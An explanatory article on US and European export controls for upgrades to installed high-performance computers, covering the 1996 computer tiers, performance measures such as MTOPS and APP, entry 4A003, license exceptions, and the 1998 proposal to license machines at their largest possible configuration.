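# Export controls on upgrades to installed high-performance computers

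## Computer tiers, performance limits and expandable machines

Export controls on high-performance computers require sellers to get government permission before sending powerful computers to certain countries or users. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a study for the US Commerce and Defense departments, trace American controls of this kind to the 1940s. The reason for them has changed little. A computer that forecasts the weather can also help to design a nuclear weapon. Officials rate each computer's speed and set a limit for each group of destinations. An upgrade is hardware that someone adds to an installed computer, or exchanges in it, to raise its performance. It can therefore put a computer over a limit that it was within when it shipped.

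Consider a server of the late 1990s with room for eight processors. Under the limits that the United States set in January 1996, a dealer could sell it to a civilian company in China without a license as long as its rating did not exceed 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, the unit then in use). Chip makers' estimates in GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999), a report by the audit agency of Congress, put a machine with four of Intel's 550-megahertz Xeon processors at 4,584 MTOPS. So the server ships. A year later the company buys four more processors, on boards that fit the empty slots, and the same server now rates 8,983 MTOPS. Had the dealer shipped it in that form, the sale would have needed a license. (The example joins a chip of 1999 to a limit that the government raised in July of that year. The difficulty is the same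 with any limit and any machine that has empty slots.)

### Licenses, control lists and the agencies that decide

An export license is a government's permission for one transaction, in which a particular item goes to a particular user for a particular purpose. Whether a seller needs one depends first on a control list, which describes goods and technologies by their technical properties. The American list for dual-use goods, those with both civil and military uses, is the Commerce Control List. Its Category 4, on computers, covers whole computers above a stated performance and also electronic assemblies, the list's term for components that work together and can be removed as a unit, such as a processor board.

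Exporters can often ship even a listed item without a license by using what the rules now call a license exception, a standing permission for sales that meet stated conditions. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, point out that an exporter who uses an exception certifies that the sale meets all the conditions. The exporter therefore makes the first judgment about the customer, and officials may not see the transaction before it takes place.

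The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency called the Bureau of Export Administration until 2002, runs the system through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The departments of State, Defense and Energy also review license applications. Energy takes part because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee known as CoCom, whose members could block one another's exports. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, is looser. Its members agree on common control lists and report some of their sales and refusals to each other, but each decides its own licenses, including any for a processor board going to Beijing. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that nothing forbids one member to sell what another has just refused to sell.

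The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) listed 36 safeguards that officials could impose on a licensed computer, several of which bear directly on upgrades. Officials could require the exporter to do all the maintenance and to keep spare parts on site to a minimum, in an area open only to the exporter's representatives, who kept an audit of every part. They could also require the user to accept a short-notice inspection at least once a year. A computer shipped under the limit without a license has no such safeguard plan, even if it is later upgraded past the limit. The difference may have been smaller in practice, because Commerce officials said in GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) that they had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring, and that the exporter was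 ultimately responsible for overseeing the safeguards.

### The four tiers of January 1996

The 1996 rule divided destination countries into four groups, called computer tiers, and applied the same computer export limits to every country in a tier. The Bureau of Export Administration (1999) later described the tiers as levels of proliferation and security risk. According to GAO, officials assigned each country to a tier based on six criteria: its weapons programs, its membership in non-proliferation agreements, the quality of its export controls, its relations with the United States, any United Nations sanctions on it, and its licensing history.

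| Tier | Examples | License needed from January 1996 | Policy on applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (28 countries) | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | None | Not applicable |
| 2 (106 countries) | South Korea, Taiwan, Poland, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS | General approval |
| 3 (50 countries) | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and proliferation users; above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian users | Case by case for military and proliferation users; general approval for civilian ones |
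| 4 (7 countries) | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Practically every computer (for Sudan and Syria, from 6 MTOPS) | General denial |

"Proliferation users" here means people working on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or on missiles. In 1998, GAO rated a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip at about 408 MTOPS. The Tier 3 limit was about five times the rating of this ordinary desktop machine for military users and about seventeen times for civilian users. The 6-MTOPS limit for Sudan and Syria excluded nearly every computer on sale.

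The Bureau of Export Administration gave reasons for the two higher limits. It expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available on open markets within two years, and it judged that machines at and above 10,000 MTOPS had a significant number of strategic uses. Both findings resemble those of Goodman and colleagues, who looked for a range between what governments could no longer control and what weapons work required. The origin of the lowest limit, 2,000 MTOPS for military users, is less clear. GAO asked how the government had chosen this figure when the study it relied on described anything below 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS as uncontrollable. Officials could neither explain the figure nor produce a document that did.

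The immediate effect was to move most sales out of the licensing system. The Commerce Department approved 395 licenses for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in fiscal year 1997, while exports rose steeply. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American firms sent 77 such machines to China and 19 to India, all without individual licenses. For every computer of 2,000 MTOPS or more, exporters did have to record the date, buyer, use, value and performance as shipped, but not the number of empty slots.

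Congress restored some controls in November 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, even to a civilian buyer. The reviewing departments had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter had to apply for a license. The server in the opening example would have gone through this review when it was first sold, but with a declared rating of 4,584 MTOPS.

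Only two of the four tiers survive by name. In January 2001 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) abolished Tier 2 and merged its countries into Tier 1. The license exception for computers in the BIS regulations now covers Tier 1, to which sellers may send computers of any power, and Tier 3, for which it lists no eligible commodities. A computer powerful enough to be on the control list therefore needs a license for China or India, unless another exception applies. Tier 4 no longer exists as a heading. Three of its countries, Iraq, Libya and Sudan, are now in Tier 3, and the regulations name the others individually. A provision on license applications requires a security plan for high-performance computers going to Tier 3 or to "Cuba, Iran, North Korea, or Syria," according to the text that CustomsMobile, a website that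 reprints the rules, checked in August 2026.

### Three measures of computing power

The United States has used three measures to set performance limits on computer exports. The 1996 tiers were based on composite theoretical performance (CTP), counted in MTOPS. CTP was meant to put computers of very different designs on one scale, so that an exporter could work out from the specifications whether a sale needed a license. GAO explained that it measures raw capacity and does not predict how fast a machine will run a given program. The measure also became outdated quickly. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2004 most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, the range in which the 1996 rule had placed its limits for Tiers 2 and 3.

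In December 2005 the Wassenaar states agreed to replace CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion calculations per second. The United States made the same change in April 2006 with *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), published in the Federal Register. APP counts only additions and multiplications on high-precision numbers of 64 bits or more. Large scientific simulations use this kind of arithmetic, so APP separated supercomputers from office machines better than CTP had.

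APP remains the measure for computers, but the controls now also use total processing performance (TPP), which measures chips. Artificial intelligence systems do much of their work with shorter, less precise numbers, which APP leaves out, and they get their power from large quantities of specialized chips. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) uses TPP and performance per unit of chip area to determine which of these chips are controlled. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the aim as limiting the help that advanced chips and supercomputers give to weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. The change matters for upgrades because CTP and APP describe a computer, so someone must first settle what the computer consists of. A chip has the same TPP wherever it is installed, and the TPP of every chip at a site can be added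 together.

### Four ways of adding power

The simplest upgrade adds processor boards to the same machine. Goodman and colleagues describe the shared-memory servers of 1995, in which all processors use one common memory and one operating system. To upgrade one, the owner switched it off, inserted the boards and restarted it. The Cray CS6400, which took up to 64 processors, could keep running programs while it detected the new ones. Most such servers needed no software changes. An entry-level version might cost a few hundred thousand dollars or less and the full version more than a million, so the main obstacle to upgrading was price. Larger "massively parallel" machines, in which each processor has its own memory, could grow a hundredfold or more, but big configurations usually needed the manufacturer's engineers. The need for engineers matters for export control because manufacturers relied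 on their service staff to know what customers had installed.

A second method is to replace the processors with the same number of faster ones. According to estimates that GAO collected, four 550-megahertz Xeon processors made a machine of 4,584 MTOPS, and four of Intel's 750-megahertz version, due by mid-2000, were expected to make one of 6,250, an increase of 36 percent with no additional slots in use. Whether an existing server will accept the newer chip depends on its design. Where it does, the new processors look much like repair parts on a shipping document, although, unlike a like-for-like repair, they raise the machine's performance.

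More memory, or faster links between processors, can also make a computer more useful without a new processor. Processors spend much of their time waiting for data. The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) observed that delays in reaching memory or other parts of the machine were shrinking very slowly, so faster processors lost more and more instructions to each wait. The United States House select committee investigating technology transfers to China reported in 1999 that programs on parallel computers typically reached 10 to 20 percent of peak speed, against 80 or 90 percent for well-tuned programs on a traditional Cray. Better links recover part of that lost speed, but a theoretical rating may barely reflect the improvement. GAO, as McLoughlin and Fergusson recount, objected to MTOPS because it left out memory retrieval times and the way the processors connect.

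The last method joins the original computer to others without changing it. A cluster is a group of separate machines that share a task over a network. In April 1998 staff at the Los Alamos National Laboratory took four days and $150,000 to build one, called Avalon, from 70 ordinary processors. The House committee reported its rating as 37,905 MTOPS, more than five times the civilian limit for Tier 3. Clusters of that period were limited by their networks. Goodman and colleagues put ordinary network connections at ten to a hundred times worse than the links inside an integrated machine, so clusters did well on work that splits into independent pieces, such as image analysis, and poorly on weather prediction. Clusters are awkward for licensing officers because every item in one can be well below the limits.

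Officials must decide whether an export rule should look at the part shipped, the system it makes, or the system it could make. The owner of the server in China ordered four more processors a year later, each rated at 1,283 MTOPS. According to GAO's account of the rules in 1999, a seller could send processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS directly to civilian users there, so the parts needed no license. Once installed, however, they made an eight-processor computer that exceeded the 7,000 MTOPS limit. The 1996 rule withheld its standing permission from items that the exporter knew would have this effect, but that is of limited use when the seller of the parts has never heard of the server. Officials could also have prevented the upgrade a year earlier by treating the half-empty machine as the full one it might become, but then buyers who never meant to fill the slots would also have had to apply for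 licenses.

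## Which added parts need a license

Current American rules apply different tests to different parts. A processor board is controlled if its maker designed it for systems that can exceed the computer limit, even if the customer's own system will stay far below that limit. Control of equipment that links separate computers depends on the speed of the link. Advanced AI chips are controlled whatever machine they go into. An exporter filling an upgrade order therefore has to classify the part before considering the buyer or the country.

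Entry 4A003 of the Commerce Control List covers digital computers, their electronic assemblies and related equipment. In the summer of 2026, the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, listed the limit for a whole computer as 70 WT. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) amended the regulations that November, but the changes described in its summary concern advanced chips and data centers, not the computer limit.

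### Rating the finished computer

Paragraph b of the entry covers computers with an APP above 70 WT. To calculate APP, the exporter takes each processor in turn and finds its peak rate, R, for additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. R is the number of such operations per clock cycle multiplied by the clock frequency. The exporter then multiplies each R by a weight, W, and adds up the results:

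APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

If R is in teraflops, the result is in weighted teraflops. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. A processor counts as a vector processor only if it has built-in instructions that calculate on whole rows of numbers at once, at least two vector units, and at least eight vector registers (small stores for the numbers in use) that each hold at least 64 numbers. The registers in common server processors hold at most eight 64-bit numbers, so those processors get the lower weight.

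Suppose a company abroad owns a server with 80 non-vector processors. Each performs 1,000 64-bit operations per cycle at 2.5 gigahertz, or 2.5 teraflops, so the server has a peak of 200 teraflops and a rating of 60 WT. The company is considering adding a board with 20 more of the same processors. The board alone has a peak of 50 teraflops and a rating of 15 WT.

| Change to the server | Calculation | Rating afterwards |
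|---|---|---|
| None | 80 × 2.5 × 0.3 | 60 WT |
| Add the board | 100 × 2.5 × 0.3 | 75 WT |
| Add a 50-teraflop board of vector processors instead | 60 + (50 × 0.9) | 105 WT |
| Exchange all 80 processors for 3-gigahertz versions | 80 × 3 × 0.3 | 72 WT |
| Add a board whose chips cannot do 64-bit arithmetic | 60 + 0 | 60 WT |
| Add memory | 80 × 2.5 × 0.3 | 60 WT |

The value in the fifth row is zero because the formula's notes assign a rate of zero to a processor without 64-bit arithmetic. The chips on that board could still be very fast at AI work. Two other entries, 3A090 and 4A090, deal with advanced AI chips and the boards that contain them.

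To calculate a computer's performance rating, exporters must use the highest rate theoretically possible. If the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure that the processors work simultaneously, exporters must assume that they do. If a processor multiplies and adds in a single step, both operations count. Slow memory or poor software does not reduce the rating.

The formula also depends on what counts as one computer. Under the notes, exporters add together processors that operate simultaneously and share memory, which means that any processor can reach any memory location through hardware alone. They do not add processors that communicate over a local network, through shared input/output connections, or by any link that relies on software. If the company put its 20 new processors in a second server and connected the two servers over an office network, it would have one computer of 60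 WT and another of 15 WT. An accelerator card in an ordinary expansion slot is probably not added either, though this is less certain because some designs let the card and the main processors read each other's memory directly. Most of today's largest systems consist of many networked servers, each of which generally counts as a separate computer under these notes.

With the new board installed, the original server rates 75 WT and falls under paragraph b. The regulations govern the server's movement and do not forbid the owner to run it. The owner may now need a license to send it on to another country where none was necessary at 60 WT. The server's total of 75 WT does not determine whether the board itself needed a license.

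### Boards that combine processors

Paragraph c covers electronic assemblies specially designed or modified to raise performance "by aggregation of processors" so that the combined APP exceeds 70 WT. Whether a board is covered depends on what it is capable of, so the exporter does not have to find out what the customer already owns, and a small order gets no special treatment.

Suppose the largest model in the server's product line takes 120 processors. At 0.75 WT each, that model rates 90 WT, so the 20-processor board is capable of contributing to a system above the limit and paragraph c applies to it. The company with the 60-WT server will cross the limit if it installs the board. A customer with a 20-processor, 15-WT server would reach only 30 WT, but paragraph c still applies to the board.

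Two notes narrow the paragraph. One limits it to assemblies that do not exceed 70 WT by themselves when shipped "unintegrated", meaning outside a computer. A board that exceeds 70 WT on its own presumably falls under paragraph b as a computer, since it would make little sense to leave a more powerful board uncontrolled.

The other note, which is the important one for upgrades, exempts a board designed specifically for one product or product family if the "maximum configuration" stays within the 70 WT limit for whole computers. If a competing line of servers stops at 90 processors, its largest model rates 67.5 WT, and the manufacturer can sell boards for it without treating them as paragraph c items. No legitimate use of those boards takes a server past 70 WT, because the servers have no slots for more than 90 processors.

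This exemption saves everyone a good deal of work, because manufacturers know the largest configuration they have designed but may not know what a customer bought secondhand or from another dealer. But a board can lose the exemption without being changed. If the competing manufacturer releases a 120-processor model that takes its existing boards, the family's largest configuration becomes 90 WT and the exemption should end, even for boards going to older and smaller servers. A manufacturer could avoid this by giving the new model its own board. The entry has no test for where one product family ends and another begins. It also leaves unclear whether "maximum" means the largest system the manufacturer sells and supports or the largest a skilled owner could assemble.

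For all destinations except embargoed or terrorism-listed countries, a further note to the entry lifts the license requirement from paragraph c assemblies that are "not capable" of exceeding 70 WT in aggregation. Because paragraph c covers only assemblies that can exceed that limit, the note seems to exempt no additional boards. Such an exception is useful when the licensing limit is higher than the listing limit, but both are currently 70 WT.

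### Links between separate computers

Computers on a network do not have a combined APP, so entry 4A003 has a separate paragraph for equipment that joins them. Paragraph g covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of digital computers of any size through external connections that carry more than 2 gigabytes a second in one direction on each link.

If that speed were the only test, the paragraph would cover a great deal of ordinary equipment. A 100-gigabit network connection, common in data centers, carries 12.5 gigabytes a second. However, a note excludes network access controllers (broadly, the interfaces through which a computer joins a network), communication channel controllers, passive connectors, and internal wiring such as backplanes, the panels into which boards plug. This leaves specialized equipment designed to make several machines work as one. The paragraph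 does not apply to an owner who expands with standard network cards, however well the resulting cluster performs.

License rules for paragraph g are also less strict than those for processor boards. The national-security controls apply to fewer destinations, and exporters can use License Exception GBS, a standing permission to ship to Country Group B, a broad list of countries that excludes China.

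An exception called LVS covers small orders. An exporter may send a Country Group B customer up to $5,000 worth of paragraph g equipment in one order, but the exception does not cover computers or assemblies under paragraphs b and c. Its conditions also address purchases made in stages. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions* (December 2025 text), exporters may not split or restructure an order to get below the dollar limit, and one customer's total for a calendar year may not exceed twelve times that limit, or $60,000 in this case.

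### License Exception APP

A processor board under paragraph c is subject to national-security controls for nearly every destination. Whether the exporter must apply for a license depends mostly on License Exception APP, which covers computers and assemblies exported "separately or as part of a system". A board shipped two years after the server therefore qualifies on the same terms as one shipped inside it.

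If the company with the 60-WT server is in Poland, a Tier 1 country, its supplier can send the 15-WT board, or enough boards to reach 750 WT, without a license. The exception's other conditions still apply. It does not cover users who work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or on missiles, and the customer may not pass the equipment to someone else without authorization. Without the second condition, dealers might buy boards in a Tier 1 country and resell them in a Tier 3 one.

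Under the rules as CustomsMobile reprints them, if the company is in China, a Tier 3 country, the supplier needs a license for the board unless another exception applies, and the application must state an APP. The same requirement would apply if the server in China had started at 15 WT and stayed well under 70 WT after the upgrade.

License Exception APP also has a sentence on upgrades, which bars exporters from using the exception for items they know will "enhance the APP beyond the eligibility limit" of the destination. Like the similar condition in the 1996 rule, it matters only where buyers can have computers up to a set rating without a license. Neither tier has such a rating today, so the sentence has almost no effect on hardware. It would become important again if the government gave Tier 3 a new allowance. Because the exception has nothing like the LVS rule on yearly totals, a supplier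 who did not know about earlier upgrades could then judge each board by itself.

A narrower rule in the same set of exceptions applies to a computer after its upgrade. The International Atomic Energy Agency and Euratom, which inspect civil nuclear programs, can receive many controlled goods under License Exception GOV. If either body uses assemblies received under this exception to take a computer above the 70-WT limit, nationals of countries on the American terrorism list may not use that computer, in person or remotely, without prior authorization from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule concerns a handful of sites, but it is a rare case in which officials control access to the upgraded computer as well as delivery of the assemblies.

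### Where repair ends and improvement begins

License Exception RPL, in section 740.10 of the regulations, lets exporters send one-for-one replacement parts without a license. Otherwise, expensive machines would sit idle while owners waited for a license to replace a failed processor board. The exception can cover a board that would need a license if it were added to the machine, and it is available for China.

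Under this section, a replacement part is one the owner needs for the immediate repair of equipment, to take the place of something defective or worn. A circuit board with its components qualifies, but a major subsystem made up of several such boards does not. Parts that improve the "capability, performance or productivity" of the equipment are not replacement parts. If a 2.5-gigahertz board in the example server burns out, the supplier can send an identical one. A 3-gigahertz board in the same slot would raise the server's performance, so it would have to qualify for export in some other way.

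The line is harder to apply when the manufacturer no longer makes the old part, as often happens with computers. Section 740.10 has no allowance for this. A supplier might set the 3-gigahertz board to run at 2.5 gigahertz and argue that the server is no better than before. That argument could succeed, because the section refers to the equipment's performance, not the part's. But APP uses the highest rate theoretically possible, and the owner may be able to undo the setting. A cautious supplier would ask the licensing officers first.

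An identical board can be an upgrade too, if the owner puts it into an empty slot and keeps the old one running. Several conditions in the exception prevent this by keeping the number of working boards constant:

- The owner must have the old part destroyed abroad or promptly return it to the supplier or to a foreign firm under the supplier's control.
- The supplier may not send parts for the owner to hold as spares, except to refill a stock that officials allowed with the original equipment.
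- The original computer must have reached its location lawfully. A supplier who did not export it has to confirm that whoever did had the necessary authority.

Officials can go further and require in the original license that every later replacement have its own license. The exception is also unavailable for computers and other goods under national-security controls in countries on the terrorism list.

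A second part of section 740.10 covers whole machines that arrive faulty or are the wrong item. The supplier may replace such a machine free of charge, but not one that has worn out, and the replacement may not be better than the machine first authorized. For most countries in Country Group D:1, a list of countries of national-security concern, the supplier must replace the machine within the warranty period or twelve months of delivery, whichever is shorter. China is on that list but is exempt from this deadline. Equipment that goes abroad for servicing and comes back may not be improved either.

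For advanced AI chips, and for boards and computers that contain them, most license exceptions are unavailable when the goods are going to countries of concern or to companies headquartered in China. The December 2025 text left only a few available, including RPL (section 740.10). A supplier could therefore replace a failed accelerator in China one for one, provided that the original had arrived lawfully. That would include chips exported before the advanced-chip controls began, but owners of smuggled chips cannot get replacements this way. RPL sets no separate speed limit or quota for advanced chips. Its general conditions still apply, including the return or destruction of the failed part, as does a general rule that withdraws all license exceptions if a party to the sale is on the government's Unverified List of foreign parties.

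### The same entry abroad

Entry 4A003 follows the common list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which other member countries also use, and the United States revises the entry when members agree on changes. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), members agreed on changes to this entry in December 2021, and the United States put them into effect on March 14, 2023, along with matching changes to License Exception APP.

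The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) also implements the controls of Wassenaar and the other international regimes. Its computer entry has the same number, 4A003, and takes the same approach to assemblies that combine processors, so exporters in Munich and Texas start from much the same analysis of a processor board. The two lists can still differ for a while because the jurisdictions adopt changes at different times, and a board can then be above the limit in one and below it in the other. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) names the Wassenaar list of December 5, 2024 as its basis, and the updated European list came out on November 14, 2025. *Check your material master*, a guide from the trade-software company AEB, reports another European update on November 19, 2026.

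Wassenaar's wording has spread to non-members such as Hong Kong. The list published by the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department applies a 24-WT limit to certain software for developing or producing computers, the same limit as in the American entry for that software.

The EU and the United States differ more in what they require after classification. According to AEB's guide, every export from the EU of an item on the European list requires a license. The EU has no counterpart to the U.S. computer tiers, although general authorizations cover many sales to close allies. In the United States, the same board can need individual approval for export to China but none for Poland.

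European governments have also begun to control boards by the chips on them. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that the 2025 update included controls that EU members supported but the international regimes could not adopt unanimously. AFM, a Spanish machine-tool industry association, lists 4A507 among the new entries. This entry covers computers, electronic assemblies and components with one or more chips from a specified group. Under both 4A507 and the similar American entry 4A090, a single listed chip is enough to make an item subject to control, and the exporter does not need to calculate the performance of the finished computer.

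Missile controls treat upgrades differently. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a separate agreement among supplier countries, and the corresponding American entry, 4A101, covers certain computers designed or modified for use in missiles. It applies to those that can run continuously from below −45°C to above 55°C, or that were built to withstand rough conditions or radiation, so doubling the number of processors would make no difference. Installing a radiation-hardened chip in an ordinary computer does not by itself bring the computer under 4A101, whereas installing one advanced AI chip does change a computer's classification under 4A090.

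A new rule changed the list of destinations for that chip control in November 2026. It restored earlier license requirements for countries of concern and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned companies there, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). All five added countries are in Tier 1, so a locally owned company in Malaysia can receive conventional processor boards of any power under License Exception APP, but a board with advanced AI chips for the same server comes under the new license requirement.

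### Parts that fall outside

Below 4A003 is a catch-all entry, 4A994, with much lower limits. It covers computers starting at 0.0128 WT, and a single processor in the example server has almost sixty times that. It also covers boards designed to combine 16 or more processors, and external links above 80 megabytes a second, with exemptions like those in 4A003. Items in this entry are controlled for anti-terrorism reasons and need a license for only a few countries, though sanctions rules add others such as Russia. Anything that fits no entry is classed as EAR99. Exports to an ordinary commercial customer in China normally need no license under either classification.

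Standard memory modules clearly fall outside paragraph c because they do not combine processors and add nothing to APP, even if they let the computer run a simulation that would not fit before. The same is largely true of storage devices and ordinary network cards. Mass-market processor chips shipped separately also fall outside paragraph c, because a bare chip is not an electronic assembly. Exporters classify them under the electronics category, where the rules for common microprocessors are light, although the list refers to additional license requirements for those of 5 gigaflops or more. The owner of the 60-WT server could order 80 faster chips as loose parts and reach 72 WT without receiving any boards covered by paragraph c.

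Some computers escape control because they are part of larger equipment. If a computer is essential to that equipment but is not its principal element, its control status depends on how the equipment is classified. The computer inside a hospital scanner, for instance, would normally be classified with the scanner.

The control list does not require a license for these parts, but other rules can. An exporter needs a license for many items that otherwise need none if it knows they are for nuclear weapons or missiles, or if the buyer is on certain government lists. Separate end-use rules also apply to parts for very large supercomputers in China. An exporter that doesn't know of such a use or buyer has little reason to stop an order for parts that are ordinary on their own.

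The separate server from the earlier example falls into this group. It is a complete machine rather than an add-on board, and with 20 conventional processors it rates 15 WT, which is below the limit for whole computers. A company in China could buy it, connect it to the first server with standard network cards, and have the same 250 teraflops as the upgraded server, though some programs would run more slowly on the pair than on one server with shared memory. The supplier would need no license under 4A003 for the second server, but would have to apply for one to supply the same 20 processors on a board for the first.

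## The case for licensing a computer at its largest possible configuration

Under American rules, a processor board's rating depends on the largest system it can go into, but a whole computer's rating depends on the processors installed when it ships. A 60-WT server can therefore go to China without a license under entry 4A003, even if its cabinet has room for enough processors to reach 90 WT. Some analysts have proposed rating computers as boards are rated, by the most powerful system their design allows. A half-empty server would then need the same license as a full one.

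Licensing officials want to know what a foreign user will be able to calculate, and they can judge that from a computer's rating at shipment only if the machine is not upgraded later. When upgrades required the manufacturer's engineers, the manufacturer at least knew about them. By 1998, GAO reported, companies were designing some high-performance computers so that owners could expand them without the seller's support or even its knowledge. In theory, an owner could buy a machine rated below the limit and quietly upgrade it beyond that limit.

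William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, opposed tighter controls, but he testified in September 1998 that a buyer could start with systems well below 2,000 MTOPS, or even below 1,000, and upgrade them to 5,000 or 6,000 or more. His testimony is in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999).

Reinsch concluded that governments could no longer control such machines. Supporters of the largest-configuration rule argue instead that officials should act at the first sale because they may not get another chance. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) gives the example of a computer that ships with one of its four processor slots filled. If officials rated it with all four filled, it would probably need a license from the start.

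### A server with sixty empty slots

Suppose that in 1998 a university in China orders a server with four processors and room for 64, as many as the Cray CS6400 could take. The first processor counts for 500 MTOPS and each further one adds 400, so with n processors the server rates 500 + 400 × (n − 1) MTOPS. The MTOPS figures are invented, but in GAO's estimates for Intel's processors, each later processor also added a little less than the first. The table compares the server's rating with the Tier 3 limits of January 1996.

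| Processors installed | Rating in MTOPS | Above the 2,000 limit for military and proliferation users? | Above the 7,000 limit for civilian users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,700 | No | No |
| 5 | 2,100 | Yes | No |
| 17 | 6,900 | Yes | No |
| 18 | 7,300 | Yes | Yes |
| 64 | 25,700 | Yes | Yes |

As shipped, the server is below both limits. It is also exempt from the special record-keeping and advance notice requirements of the time, which did not apply below 2,000 MTOPS. The reviewing departments would probably never have heard of this sale, although the cabinet could hold fifteen times the computing power it shipped with.

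At its largest configuration, the server rates 25,700 MTOPS, more than three and a half times the civilian limit. The university would need a license before the first four processors left the factory. Officials could refuse the license or approve the sale with safeguards on maintenance and spare parts. The rule would still have to state whether this license also covered the 60 processors the university might order later.

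According to GAO, supporters argued that the rule would prevent buyers from increasing a system's power without the government's knowledge. This slightly overstates the rule's effect, since a university with a license could still fill the slots without telling anyone. But officials would already have taken all 64 processors into account when they approved the sale.

### The proposal of 1998 and what became of it

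*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), a follow-up to the Stanford University study behind the 1996 limits, discussed licensing computers at their largest possible configuration. It examined whether three conditions for effective control still held: important security problems that only powerful computers could solve, countries of concern able to work on those problems, and features of the computers that made control possible. It concluded that hardware controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past."

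Expandable machines weaken the third condition. When the Commerce Department released the study, the Bureau of Export Administration listed more open designs among the trends that made computers easier to expand. It also said that the level of computing power a government could control depended partly on how far machines could be expanded and how much they relied on the seller's support. According to GAO, the study described a proposal for officials to review each computer "at its highest attainable level" instead of as exported. This would remove the concern about upgrades that neither exporters nor the government knew about. GAO said it had not evaluated the study's analysis.

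In September 1998 GAO recommended that the Commerce Department, with four other agencies, study two options, but it did not recommend adopting either. One was to review computers at their highest scalable performance. The other was to require manufacturers to physically modify machines for Tier 3 so that owners could not upgrade them beyond the allowed level. GAO had found no government review of either option. Harold Johnson, the GAO official who presented the report to the Senate, called the options "just some suggestions." He also wanted them to wait for a separate Defense Department assessment of how countries of concern used powerful computers and what threat this posed.

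The Defense Department told GAO that it would consider additional options in its continuing review of export controls. The other agencies did not comment on the recommendation. GAO's online record marks the recommendation "Closed – Implemented," but the explanation underneath hardly supports the label. The Commerce and Defense departments had studied a few possible replacements for the MTOPS measure but neither of GAO's options, and they planned no further action. The threat assessment that Johnson wanted first did not take place either, because the Defense Department considered it unnecessary.

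GAO's December 2000 report lists three replacements that a Commerce advisory committee had considered: counting a computer's processors, measuring its power dissipation, and using a standard performance test. An appendix includes the largest-configuration rule, now called "end-user attainable performance," among twelve ideas that the government had not comprehensively evaluated. GAO did not assess their feasibility. It recommended that a panel of experts do so, but Commerce and Defense replied that they were already reviewing similar issues and provided no documents when GAO asked for them. The case for the rule therefore has to rest on argument and on evidence collected for other purposes. GAO's reports contain no estimate of how many additional licenses the rule would require.

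### Small buyers and foreign competitors

Many customers buy an expandable computer in case they need more capacity later, and never fill it. Under the rule, the university with four processors would apply for the same license as a laboratory that wanted all 64. There could be many such buyers. Reinsch testified that by 1998 manufacturers had sold thousands of computers rated between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, and tens of thousands between 400 and 1,000. He did not say how many had enough empty slots to exceed a limit, but even a modest share would have overwhelmed a licensing system that received 125 applications for computers in fiscal year 1997.

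There is some evidence that having to apply for a license deters sellers. Under the advance-notice procedure, the reviewing departments objected to about 15 or 16 percent of proposed sales. Reinsch said his office returned most of the resulting license applications because it lacked the information to process them, and that many exporters did not try again. He could not tell whether they had found the process too much trouble, lost the sale for other reasons, or expected a refusal.

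Supporters can reply that a license requirement would usually delay the university's purchase rather than block it, because the 1996 policy for civilian buyers in Tier 3 was general approval. A buyer with no plans to expand could also avoid the application by choosing a smaller cabinet, if the manufacturer sold one at no higher price. A version with room for 17 processors would rate 6,900 MTOPS at its largest configuration, so the university could buy it without a license. The government could soften the rule further by raising the limit at the same time. GAO described a variant that would keep the MTOPS measure and adjust the control level to account for the larger ratings.

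Reinsch's main worry about tighter controls was that American manufacturers would lose business to foreign companies. He told the Senate that if Congress or the regulations shut American manufacturers out of a market, Korean, Taiwanese and European firms would be competing at the high end within nine to twelve months. He thought this would also harm the American military, which bought its computers from the American manufacturers. Military orders were less than a tenth of their business, while exports brought in about half of their revenue, some of which paid for research on new machines.

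GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a companion report on foreign suppliers, found few signs of foreign competition. American manufacturers could not name a sale in Tier 3 countries that they had lost to a foreign company, and they competed mostly with one another. Two of the three Japanese companies that sold computers worldwide reported no sales to Tier 3. Only one German company reported any, and those were few. Japan and Germany also required licenses to export computers above 2,000 MTOPS to certain destinations.

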